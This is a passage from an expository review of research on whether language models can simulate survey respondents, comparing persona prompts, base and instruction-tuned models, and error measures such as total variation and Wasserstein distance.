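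Personas affected groups slightly differently, which the averages don't show. With personas, exact matches for people on low incomes rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for Llama and from 36.9% to 38.5% for Qwen. For people with higher education, whom the models already matched better, Llama's score fell from 38.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's stayed at 41.3%. The models' default answers may suit educated people, with a persona mostly helping where the default fits badly, but these differences are too small to establish that. The models were also small, and Taday Morocho and colleagues used one prompt wording and one answer per question.

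A persona can also move answers in the wrong direction. In the questionnaires on abortion stigma, four of the five models gave Black women higher scores than White women for worry about being judged, but in the original survey of clinic patients, Black women scored lower. Worry about judgment was the lowest of the four kinds of stigma among those patients, but most models gave it the highest score. The comparison relies on one sample of US patients, so Sharma and colleagues treat a single mismatch as a reason to look closer and a mismatch that recurs across models as stronger evidence.

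Exact matching has a further weakness, which is that it rewards a model for ignoring disagreement. Suppose 60% of a group choose one option and 40% choose the other, and the persona gives no clue as to who chose which. A model that always gives the majority answer matches 60% of people. A model that gives the two answers in the right proportions, but at random, matches only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

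or 52%. The second model describes the group perfectly and gets the lower score. Variety therefore needs its own test.

### Less varied than people, and more like an outsider's view

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) ran such a test with 3,200 human participants in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. The test covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as a member of a group they did not belong to, such as a White person answering as a Black person would. Four tuned models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions after a prompt to "speak from the perspective of" someone with a given identity. The study collected 100 answers per identity from each source.

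The researchers then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity, based on shared words, on meaning, and on a five-point rating of each answer. The table shows in how many comparisons, across all models and measures, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Persona | What life is like in America | Political opinions |
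|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |

The pattern holds across several ways of measuring, though the six measures are not independent tests because they use the same answers. One example of the pattern is GPT-4's answer when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision. It wrote that its views came from "the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". A sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes every opinion in this way. When the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword something positively, the personas made little difference and the effect did not appear.

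Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. People seldom state their race or eyesight when they write about immigration, and a text that does mention a group may well come from someone outside it. A label such as "person with impaired vision" therefore leads the model to draw on text about the group as much as text by its members. They expected White people to be affected too, because other people mention whiteness more often than White people do.

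The models' answers were also more alike than people's, for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five rating categories. That figure needs some caution because participants rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models'. The measures based on wording and meaning avoid this problem and also showed less variety in the models' answers.

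Raising the temperature did not make GPT-4's answers as varied as people's. At a setting of 1.4, the model began to write nonsense. Its answers then contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's but still varied less in meaning.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the loss function, arguing that training rewards a model for the more likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because the loss is lowest when a model predicts the true proportions. If 70% of a group give one answer and 30% another, the average next-token loss is 0.61 for a model that predicts those proportions, but 1.39 for one that predicts 99% and 1%. Something else must narrow the answers. Instruction tuning is an obvious candidate, but all four models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't separate its effect from that of pretraining.

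#### Flattering stereotypes

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote more stereotyped descriptions than people did. Cheng and colleagues counted words from published lists of racial stereotypes in the models' first-person portraits of Black and White people and in texts that crowd workers had written for the same prompt. The models used the listed words more often, but only those that sound neutral or positive, such as "tall" and "athletic". The crowd workers used a wider range of words from the lists.

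Counting words from a list of stereotypes is an imprecise way to measure stereotyping. GPT-3.5's portraits of White people contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its portraits of Black people did, presumably because the list includes words like "tall" that can describe anyone. Cheng and colleagues therefore also looked for words that appear significantly more often in portraits of one group than in those of White people or men. For Black women, these included "strength" and "resilient", which a check for insults would miss.

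### Why the form of the prompt still matters

Instruction tuning gets a model to respond to "You are a Hispanic woman", but doesn't make every way of describing that woman equivalent. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine kinds of persona prompt on five tuned models. They combined three ways of introducing the role with three ways of indicating the group:

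| Introducing the role | Indicating the group |
|---|---|
| Direct: "You are…" | Name: "Ms. Garcia" |
| Third person: "Think of…" | Description: "a Hispanic woman" |
| Interview: the person has already answered questions about race and gender | Category: "a person of gender 'female'" |

The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. Names and interviews both reduced the use of words that set a group apart from White people or men. In most of the models, they also made the texts more varied.

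The most striking effect was on the language of the responses. All the prompts were in English, but when they described the persona in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), a language detector classed 98.8% of the self-descriptions that OLMo-2-32B wrote for Hispanic personas as not English. With the interview, it classed none that way, so the model was able to write in English as a Hispanic person.

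This fits the idea that a tuned model is still continuing a text. A request to think of a Hispanic woman resembles the start of a character sketch, where an author who has named an ethnicity usually makes it part of the portrayal. In an interview, ethnicity is one answer among several, and the woman herself speaks next. Lutz and colleagues similarly suggest that small differences in wording activate different associations, but they did not test the mechanism.

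Names may work because a surname is only a weak clue to ethnicity. The models sometimes misread it, for example by portraying a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a Parisian. Output that varies less between groups could therefore mean that the model has fewer stereotypes to draw on, or that it has barely identified the group.

A survey test helps to tell these apart, because a good simulation's survey answers should differ between groups. Lutz and colleagues used 100 OpinionQA questions and measured the distance between the model's answer distribution and each group's. The figures below are averages for OLMo-2-7B. Lower is better, and random answers would score 0.25.

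| | Direct | Third person | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Description | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Category | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Interviews that explicitly stated the group made the answers slightly closer to real people's answers, but names did not. However, Wang and colleagues found that names such as "Darnell Pierre" often made answers about politics and life in America more like those of Black participants, so names may help more with open questions than with multiple choice.

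#### Why a small model beat a large one

OLMo-2-7B matched the survey answers best of the five models, while Llama-3.3-70B, ten times its size, did worse than random answers. The larger model was good at picking each group's most common answer, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999, which probably hurt its score in the same way as text-davinci-003's.

That doesn't explain all of OLMo-2-7B's advantage. The model also wrote the most varied self-descriptions, with the fewest words that set groups apart, and neither measure uses answer probabilities.

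### When personas help

The case for persona prompts is strongest when researchers want to know how answers vary across a whole population and have more than demographic information about its members. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using a long-running panel of Dutch households. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 pre-2023 information about 500 people and asked the models to predict each person's answers to later questions. These are GPT-5.4's results on the panel's regular questionnaires.

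| Information about the person | Exact matches | Distance from the real answer distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The answer distribution moved much closer to the real one, while exact matches with individuals' answers rose by only about five points. Part of the first gain may come from variety in the prompts. Without information about each person, the model received the same question 500 times, and tuned models tend to repeat themselves. The distribution also can't show whether each persona fits its own person, since swapping two people's predicted answers would leave it unchanged. The gain in exact matches is better evidence that the model used the information about each person.

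The personas failed to reproduce the groups of like-minded respondents that many social scientists look for. When Jia and colleagues clustered the real people and the simulated ones, the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common in nearly every test. Personas did best on topics such as family, politics and religion, where a person's background and earlier answers are very informative, and worse on leisure, personality and social life.

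*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), examines which questions personas help with and which attributes make them useful. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. From each survey, they picked ten questions that people largely agreed on and ten that divided them, and they built every persona from five attributes. On average, adding personas brought the models' answer distribution closer to the real one, and personas worked best on the divisive questions. Without personas, the models did better on the questions where people agreed.

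Jia and colleagues found that their personas were most accurate where people gave similar answers, which seems to be the reverse but is compatible with the other result. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model can match most people without knowing who they are, so accuracy is high but a persona adds little. Information about the person becomes valuable when people are divided, because no single answer can match them all, though many individual predictions will still be wrong.

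The choice of attributes mattered too. Of six methods, picking the five attributes most strongly correlated with people's answers to the question worked best. It did better than asking the language model which attributes to use. This helps explain why Taday Morocho and colleagues found no benefit on the same American survey. They used the same demographic facts for every question, while Fröhling and colleagues could include attitudes and behavior relevant to each question. Also, one study scored individual matches, while the other scored the whole population's answers.

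Choosing attributes this way requires real people's answers to the same or a similar question, so it suits a researcher who is updating or extending an existing survey better than one who has no data. Fröhling and colleagues did not test randomly chosen attributes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement any five facts would produce just by making the prompts differ.

A more detailed persona doesn't help if it describes the wrong people. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tested personas built from anonymized public records of people's behavior. Personas from sources unrelated to the survey's subject rarely did better than basic demographics, largely because the people in those sources differed from the population surveyed. Accurately assigning personas to the demographic groups they were meant to represent improved the simulation substantially.

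## Which reproduces a group's answers better, a base model or its instruction-tuned version?

A base model usually reproduces a group's answers better when it answers as one member of the group at a time and the researcher tallies many such answers. Its instruction-tuned version usually does better when asked what percentage of the group would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call the first task *emulation* and the second *estimation*. They argue that earlier studies disagree largely because they treat the two as one task.

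### Two ways to measure the error

Both tasks produce a percentage for each option, which researchers then compare with a survey. *Total variation distance* (TV) adds up the differences and halves the sum:

TV = ½ × (|h₁ − m₁| + … + |hₙ − mₙ|)

Here h₁ is the share of people who chose the first option, and m₁ is the model's share. The result is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change to match the survey.

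The *Wasserstein distance* (W), which Santurkar and colleagues used for OpinionQA, also counts how far along the scale those answers would have to move. If Hₖ and Mₖ are the shares of people and of model answers that fall on option k or an earlier one, then

W = |H₁ − M₁| + … + |Hₙ₋₁ − Mₙ₋₁|

Suppose a survey asks how well a household is getting by, with four options from 1 (living comfortably) to 4 (not having enough for basic expenses). The figures in this example are invented.

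| Answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | TV | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 35% | 20% | 5% | | |
| Model A | 20% | 55% | 20% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 20% | 35% | 20% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Same share for every option | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Only the most common answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.90 |

For model B, TV is ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20. The running totals are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.95 for people and 0.20, 0.55 and 0.75 for the model, so W is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60. Models A and B have the same TV because both misplace a fifth of the answers. W is higher for model B because it moves those answers three steps, from comfortable to desperate, while model A moves them one step.

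As on OpinionQA, a flat guess (the fourth row) scores better than a model that always gives the group's most common answer. A base model's score therefore means little unless it is compared with a flat guess's score on the same questions.

### Answering as individuals, or stating the percentages

Grief-Albert and colleagues took 59 four-option questions on economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. They tested three matched pairs with no group named and with each of six groups named: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

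For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times without seeing the answer options. Another language model then matched each answer to an option, and agreed with a human reader on 74% of the 200 answers they both classified. Base models received an interview in which the participant had already said, for example, "I am a Democrat." Tuned models were instructed in a system prompt to answer as a person with that attribute would.

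For estimation, tuned models were asked for percentages. Base models continued a text that introduced the group's estimated answer distribution and stopped just before the first number. The table shows errors averaged over the six groups and the prompts that didn't specify a group.

| Model | TV, emulation | W, emulation | TV, estimation | W, estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
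| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (tuned) | | | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Flat guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In all three pairs, the base model emulated every group better than its tuned version did, on both measures. The tuned models' answers to the same question overlapped 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' did, measured by shared two-word sequences, even though the temperature had been raised to 1.5 to encourage variety.

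Beating the tuned version is a weak test, though, because a flat guess also beat all three tuned models on TV. The base models beat the flat guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on W but only 11 of 21 on TV. The TV results for the largest pair show where the base models fell short.

| Group | Olmo 3 32B, base | Olmo 3 32B, tuned | Flat guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.251 |
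| Democrats | 0.260 | 0.404 | 0.325 |
| Very liberal people | 0.281 | 0.399 | 0.343 |
| Republicans | 0.299 | 0.421 | 0.250 |
| Very conservative people | 0.284 | 0.475 | 0.235 |
| Protestants | 0.257 | 0.412 | 0.245 |
| Upper-income people | 0.281 | 0.450 | 0.247 |

All three base models beat the flat guess for Democrats and very liberal people, and none did for Republicans or very conservative people. A base model's error hardly changes from group to group, but the flat guess does better for groups whose real answers are more evenly spread.

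The tuned version estimated better than the base model in two pairs and about equally well in the smallest. In those same two pairs, a researcher who only needs percentages would also get more accurate ones by asking the tuned model directly than by counting the base model's simulated answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most accurate results of all, but it has no public base version to compare it with.

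*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found the same gap within one tuned model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 100 OpinionQA questions as each of 100 personas, and the resulting percentages had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from the real ones. When it was asked once for the population's percentages, without personas, the average TV fell to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these stated percentages were least accurate, they were closer to the real ones than the persona results were (0.34 against 0.49).

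The personas failed partly because their answers varied too little. When the researchers asked each persona the same question 50 times, 57% of the persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Varying the question's wording and the order of its options between calls lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.36. The added variety was more than noise, because it also brought the gap between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real gap.

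### Differences between the groups

A model could match each group's answers fairly well and still make the groups answer alike. Grief-Albert and colleagues checked for this by measuring the TV between the two groups' answers in each of the 15 possible pairs, first among real people and then in each model's emulated answers.

| Model | Rank correlation with the real differences | Size of differences (real = 1) |
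|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.35 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.59 | 2.06 |

The correlation shows whether groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model's answers. Base models had higher correlations in two pairs, and the 32-billion-parameter pair was almost tied. The two kinds of model differed more clearly in the size of the gaps between groups. Base models shrank the gaps to about 70% of their size in the survey, while tuned models doubled them.

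Grief-Albert and colleagues note that the doubling is consistent with stereotyping, but a loss of variety would also produce it. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans agree with a statement, so the TV between the parties is 0.10. If a model always gives each party's most common answer, every simulated Democrat agrees and every simulated Republican disagrees, which raises the TV to 1. The shrinking could also have a simple cause. If a base model answered at random 30% of the time, every difference would shrink to 70% of its actual size.

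### Does naming the group help?

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared each model's answers with and without a description of the group. It tested 23 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 matched pairs, on three tasks that people disagree about: how offensive a Reddit comment is, how polite a work email is, and how intimate a tweet is. The people who rated these texts on five-point scales also reported their gender, age, race and education.

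The researchers took the probability of each rating from the model's next-token distribution. They used OpinionQA's alignment formula to score how closely these probabilities matched a group's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. For five-point ratings, a 0.01 change in the score is equivalent to moving 4% of the ratings by one step.

Naming the group improved the match with people's answers for 10 of the 11 base models, but the average gain across base models was only 0.014. Among the 12 tuned models, it helped five, left two unchanged and hurt five. Tuned models were already 0.077 ahead without any profile, so they still matched people better on average after the base models' gain. Larger tuned models matched people better, but across all 23 models, size was almost unrelated to how much a profile helped.

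The tests differ in ways that could explain why the tuned models lead here but do poorly at emulation. Rating a text requires judging the text itself, and tuning may improve that judgment for every group at once. The human data also favor a confident model. Each text had about six ratings, which the researchers split by group, so a group's "distribution" was sometimes one person's rating. A flat guess scores between 0.5 and 0.7 against a single rating, whereas a confident correct answer scores close to 1. Spreading the probability helps a model's score much more on a Pew question with thousands of respondents.

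#### Majority and minority groups

Naming the group in the prompt brought base models' answers closer, on average, to those of every group. It brought tuned models' answers closer to those of White people, men, and people with a college degree or no more than a high school education, but further from those of Asian people, Black people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was for Black people, at 0.033, so tuned models matched Black raters better when the prompt did not mention race.

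Most of the harm came from the task on offensive comments, where naming the group lowered the tuned models' match by 0.074 for Black people, 0.035 each for Asian people and women, and 0.087 for Black women. The drop for Black women is like moving 35% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. On the politeness task, naming the group didn't lower the match for any minority group.

Even without a profile, base models matched White raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.089, and tuned models did so by 0.047. Much of the base models' gap came from the data, because White people gave more ratings, which were therefore more spread out. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one rating per group for each text, the base models' gap shrank greatly and reversed in a few of them, but every tuned model still matched White raters better. Naming the group widened the tuned models' gap.

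#### Did the models know how the groups differ?

Profiles could have improved base models' match with people's ratings for a reason unrelated to the groups. Without a profile, base models rated comments as more offensive than people did. Almost any profile lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings in general. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became, with a correlation of −0.93.

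Subtracting the shift for one group from the shift for another removes whatever all profiles have in common. The table shows these differences, calculated from the study's average ratings, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Black raters minus White raters | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
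| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |

On offensiveness, base models came close to the real difference, while tuned models exaggerated it by half. Tuned models were more accurate on intimacy, and both kinds got the direction of the difference wrong on politeness. Tuned models also rated comments 0.043 higher on offensiveness when answering as women than when answering as men, although the real women and men hardly differed. Base models made the same error, but it was less than half as large. So base models exaggerate less when given a group's name, but that is weak evidence that they have learned how the group rates texts.

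In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) studied individuals instead of groups. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model assigned to each person's actual responses. Base models predicted the responses better than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison. But adding facts such as the person's age, nationality and education made almost no difference to either kind of model's predictions. The base models were therefore better at predicting people in general, rather than better at using a description of a particular person.

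### Where people agree and where they differ

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and gambling choices, and tested 45 models. Their score sets a flat guess at 0 and a perfect match at 100:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, flat guess))

In the household example, model A scores 100 × (1 − 0.20 / 0.25) = 20, and the model that gives only the most common answer scores −140. The benchmark replaces the denominator with its average over a dataset, because a question that splits people evenly would make the denominator zero.

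| Matched pair | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Tuning hurt most of the smaller models and helped the larger ones. It also mattered how much people disagreed, which the researchers measured with *normalized entropy*:

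normalized entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. Across 13 matched pairs, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit fell steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question means a split of roughly 76 to 24. Above that, the base models were better. The household example has an entropy of 0.87, so it would be a question where tuning hurts.

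Hu, Baumann and colleagues then used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to split the effect of tuning into two parts. Tuning lowered the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11, and each additional point of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, so the less varied predictions lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Tuning's other effects raised it by 6.5 points, for a net gain of 4.7.

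Some of the 6.5 points may come from a difference in tasks, although the researchers suggest that they come from better instruction following. Base models chose an answer, and the researchers read the probability of each option, while tuned models stated percentages. SimBench therefore compares base models on a task close to emulation with tuned models on estimation. When the researchers instead read option probabilities from the tuned models, these models all scored much lower, many of them far below zero. SimBench's finding that large tuned models do better fits what Grief-Albert and colleagues found for estimation, but it doesn't show that tuned models are better at answering as people.

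### What else could tilt the comparison?

#### Different prompts for the two models

Grief-Albert and colleagues used an interview format to prompt base models and a direct instruction to prompt tuned models. Each format suits its model, but they asked tuned models for "the response that a person with the following attribute would give". A model that follows this instruction well might reasonably give the most typical response every time, which would produce a poor sample, so part of the lost variety could come from the wording.

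In SimBench, by contrast, the base models' scores may be too low, because the prompt began "You are a group of individuals with these shared characteristics" and then told them to answer without explanation.

Occhipinti and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both models the same text, apart from the chat markers for tuned models. They also repeated the whole test with an interview in which the rater states the profile. No group's result changed by more than 0.007 for base models, but for tuned models the effect of naming the group fell by another 0.020 on average and became negative for all 16 groups. The command-like profile therefore doesn't explain the tuned models' weaker results on these tasks.

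#### Answers that never reach the score

In the interviews, 13% to 21% of the base models' outputs contained no usable answer, and Grief-Albert and colleagues left them out. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring what researchers can learn about a group from a model, but it makes base models look more convenient than they are, because a researcher who wants 1,000 simulated respondents has to generate more than that and filter out the unusable ones.

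#### The order of the options

When researchers read the probability of "A" or "B" as the next token, they may be measuring the model's preference for that letter or its position. *Beyond Marginal Distributions (2026)* reversed the answer scale for a small tuned model, and the model's average answers shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Santurkar and colleagues found a much milder effect. Shuffling the options slightly lowered every model's score but didn't change how the models ranked.

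Shuffling the answer options also doesn't solve the problem for base models. A model that always picks the first option will appear to spread its answers evenly over many random orders, and an even spread scores well. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models (2023)* found that base models' answers became more evenly spread as the models got larger, often matching a uniform distribution, regardless of the question or how people had answered it.

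This is why Grief-Albert and colleagues had their models answer in free text. They also ran a version with option letters on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base models did better at every size, but the largest was close to guessing evenly across the options. Base models were therefore better at emulation with both methods, though the free-text result is more convincing.

#### No base versions of the strongest models

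Developers don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so nobody outside these companies can check whether the pattern holds for those models. Trends among smaller models don't settle the question. Binz and colleagues found that base models' advantage grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations over four generations of Qwen. In SimBench, tuned models gained more from size than base models did, but the tuned models were stating percentages.

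The open models are also an imperfect substitute. Olmo 3 Base was already trained on instructions and responses before its post-training, so comparing it with its tuned version shows only the effect of further tuning.

### Why do tuned models give less varied answers?

One explanation is that tuning only sharpens the model's probabilities. Raising each probability to a power k and rescaling has this effect:

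sharpened pᵢ = pᵢᵏ / (p₁ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ)

With k = 10, a split of 60% to 40% becomes 98% to 2%. The most common answer stays the same, but the model gives it far too often. This would explain the repetition and the doubled differences between groups, even if what the model has learned about people has not changed.

Grief-Albert and colleagues favor a different account, based on the persona selection model. When told to answer as a Democrat, a tuned model may produce the Assistant playing a Democrat, so every simulated Democrat reflects one character's idea of Democrats. A base model can draw directly on the many different Democrats in its training text. The same account explains why tuned models estimate public opinion well, since a helpful assistant asked a factual question about it will use what the model learned in training.

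Sharpening alone doesn't fit all the evidence, so tuning must also change which answers are most probable. If sharpening were the only change, a tuned model's top answer would be right as often as the base model's, but Binz and colleagues found that tuned models' accuracy also fell. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only whether the model's most probable rating was also the group's most common one. Base models' average gain from naming the group rose to 0.032, tuned models' average gain stayed near zero, and the effect kept the same direction for 14 of the 16 groups.

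That is still not evidence for a single character, because training could also change a model's answers directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest finding the training stage at which the variety disappears and checking whether answers for different groups pass through the same internal representations. A simpler first test would be to flatten the tuned model's option probabilities until they are as spread out as the base model's, then compare both models with the survey. Any remaining difference in how well they match it would have to come from something other than sharpening.

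#### Which training causes the loss?

Jang and colleagues studied the loss in a simple task where a model had to pick options at random in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. Over 200 attempts at each of five tasks, the three base models' answers had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.19 to 0.20 from the target proportions, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for their tuned versions. Since the prompt gave the right proportions, ignorance of a group can't explain the errors. The base models were also unreliable, and missed badly on both uneven five-option tasks.

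For OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training does not always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mainly code, had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54.

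In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, one of the models in the emulation test, through three kinds of post-training. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and contested questions, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The figures give this variety as a percentage of the base model's.

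| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93 |

The Think and Instruct versions went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Two other language models had written all of the Think version's examples, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. Making the Think version answer without reasoning first didn't restore the variety, so the loss was in the model's parameters, not its output format.

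Reinforcement learning on the base model alone did little damage in this case, but it can have a large effect when the reward favors one opinion. For the kind of training behind InstructGPT, leaving out the pretraining text, the best possible result has a simple form:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose a model gives two opinions equally often, and the reward model scores one of them just 0.1 higher, perhaps because slightly more labelers shared it. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.02, as OpenAI set it, the odds become e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and the model gives the less favored opinion less than 1% of the time. Real training stops well before reaching these odds, but it shifts them in the same direction.

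Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how well a model can still give the other side's answers after such one-sided training. They trained three models, including GPT-4.1 mini, on everyday decisions where the "right" answer always reflected one value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon favored that value in their answers to nearly every new question. With more training, they increasingly did so even when the prompt told them to answer according to the opposite value.

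On most of the questions where the models failed to follow the instruction, they also failed to identify which of the two answers expressed the requested value, so they were mostly not refusing. Training can therefore damage more than the variety of a model's output, although few developers would train a model this one-sidedly. Further training only on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability, and the models mostly kept their default opinions.
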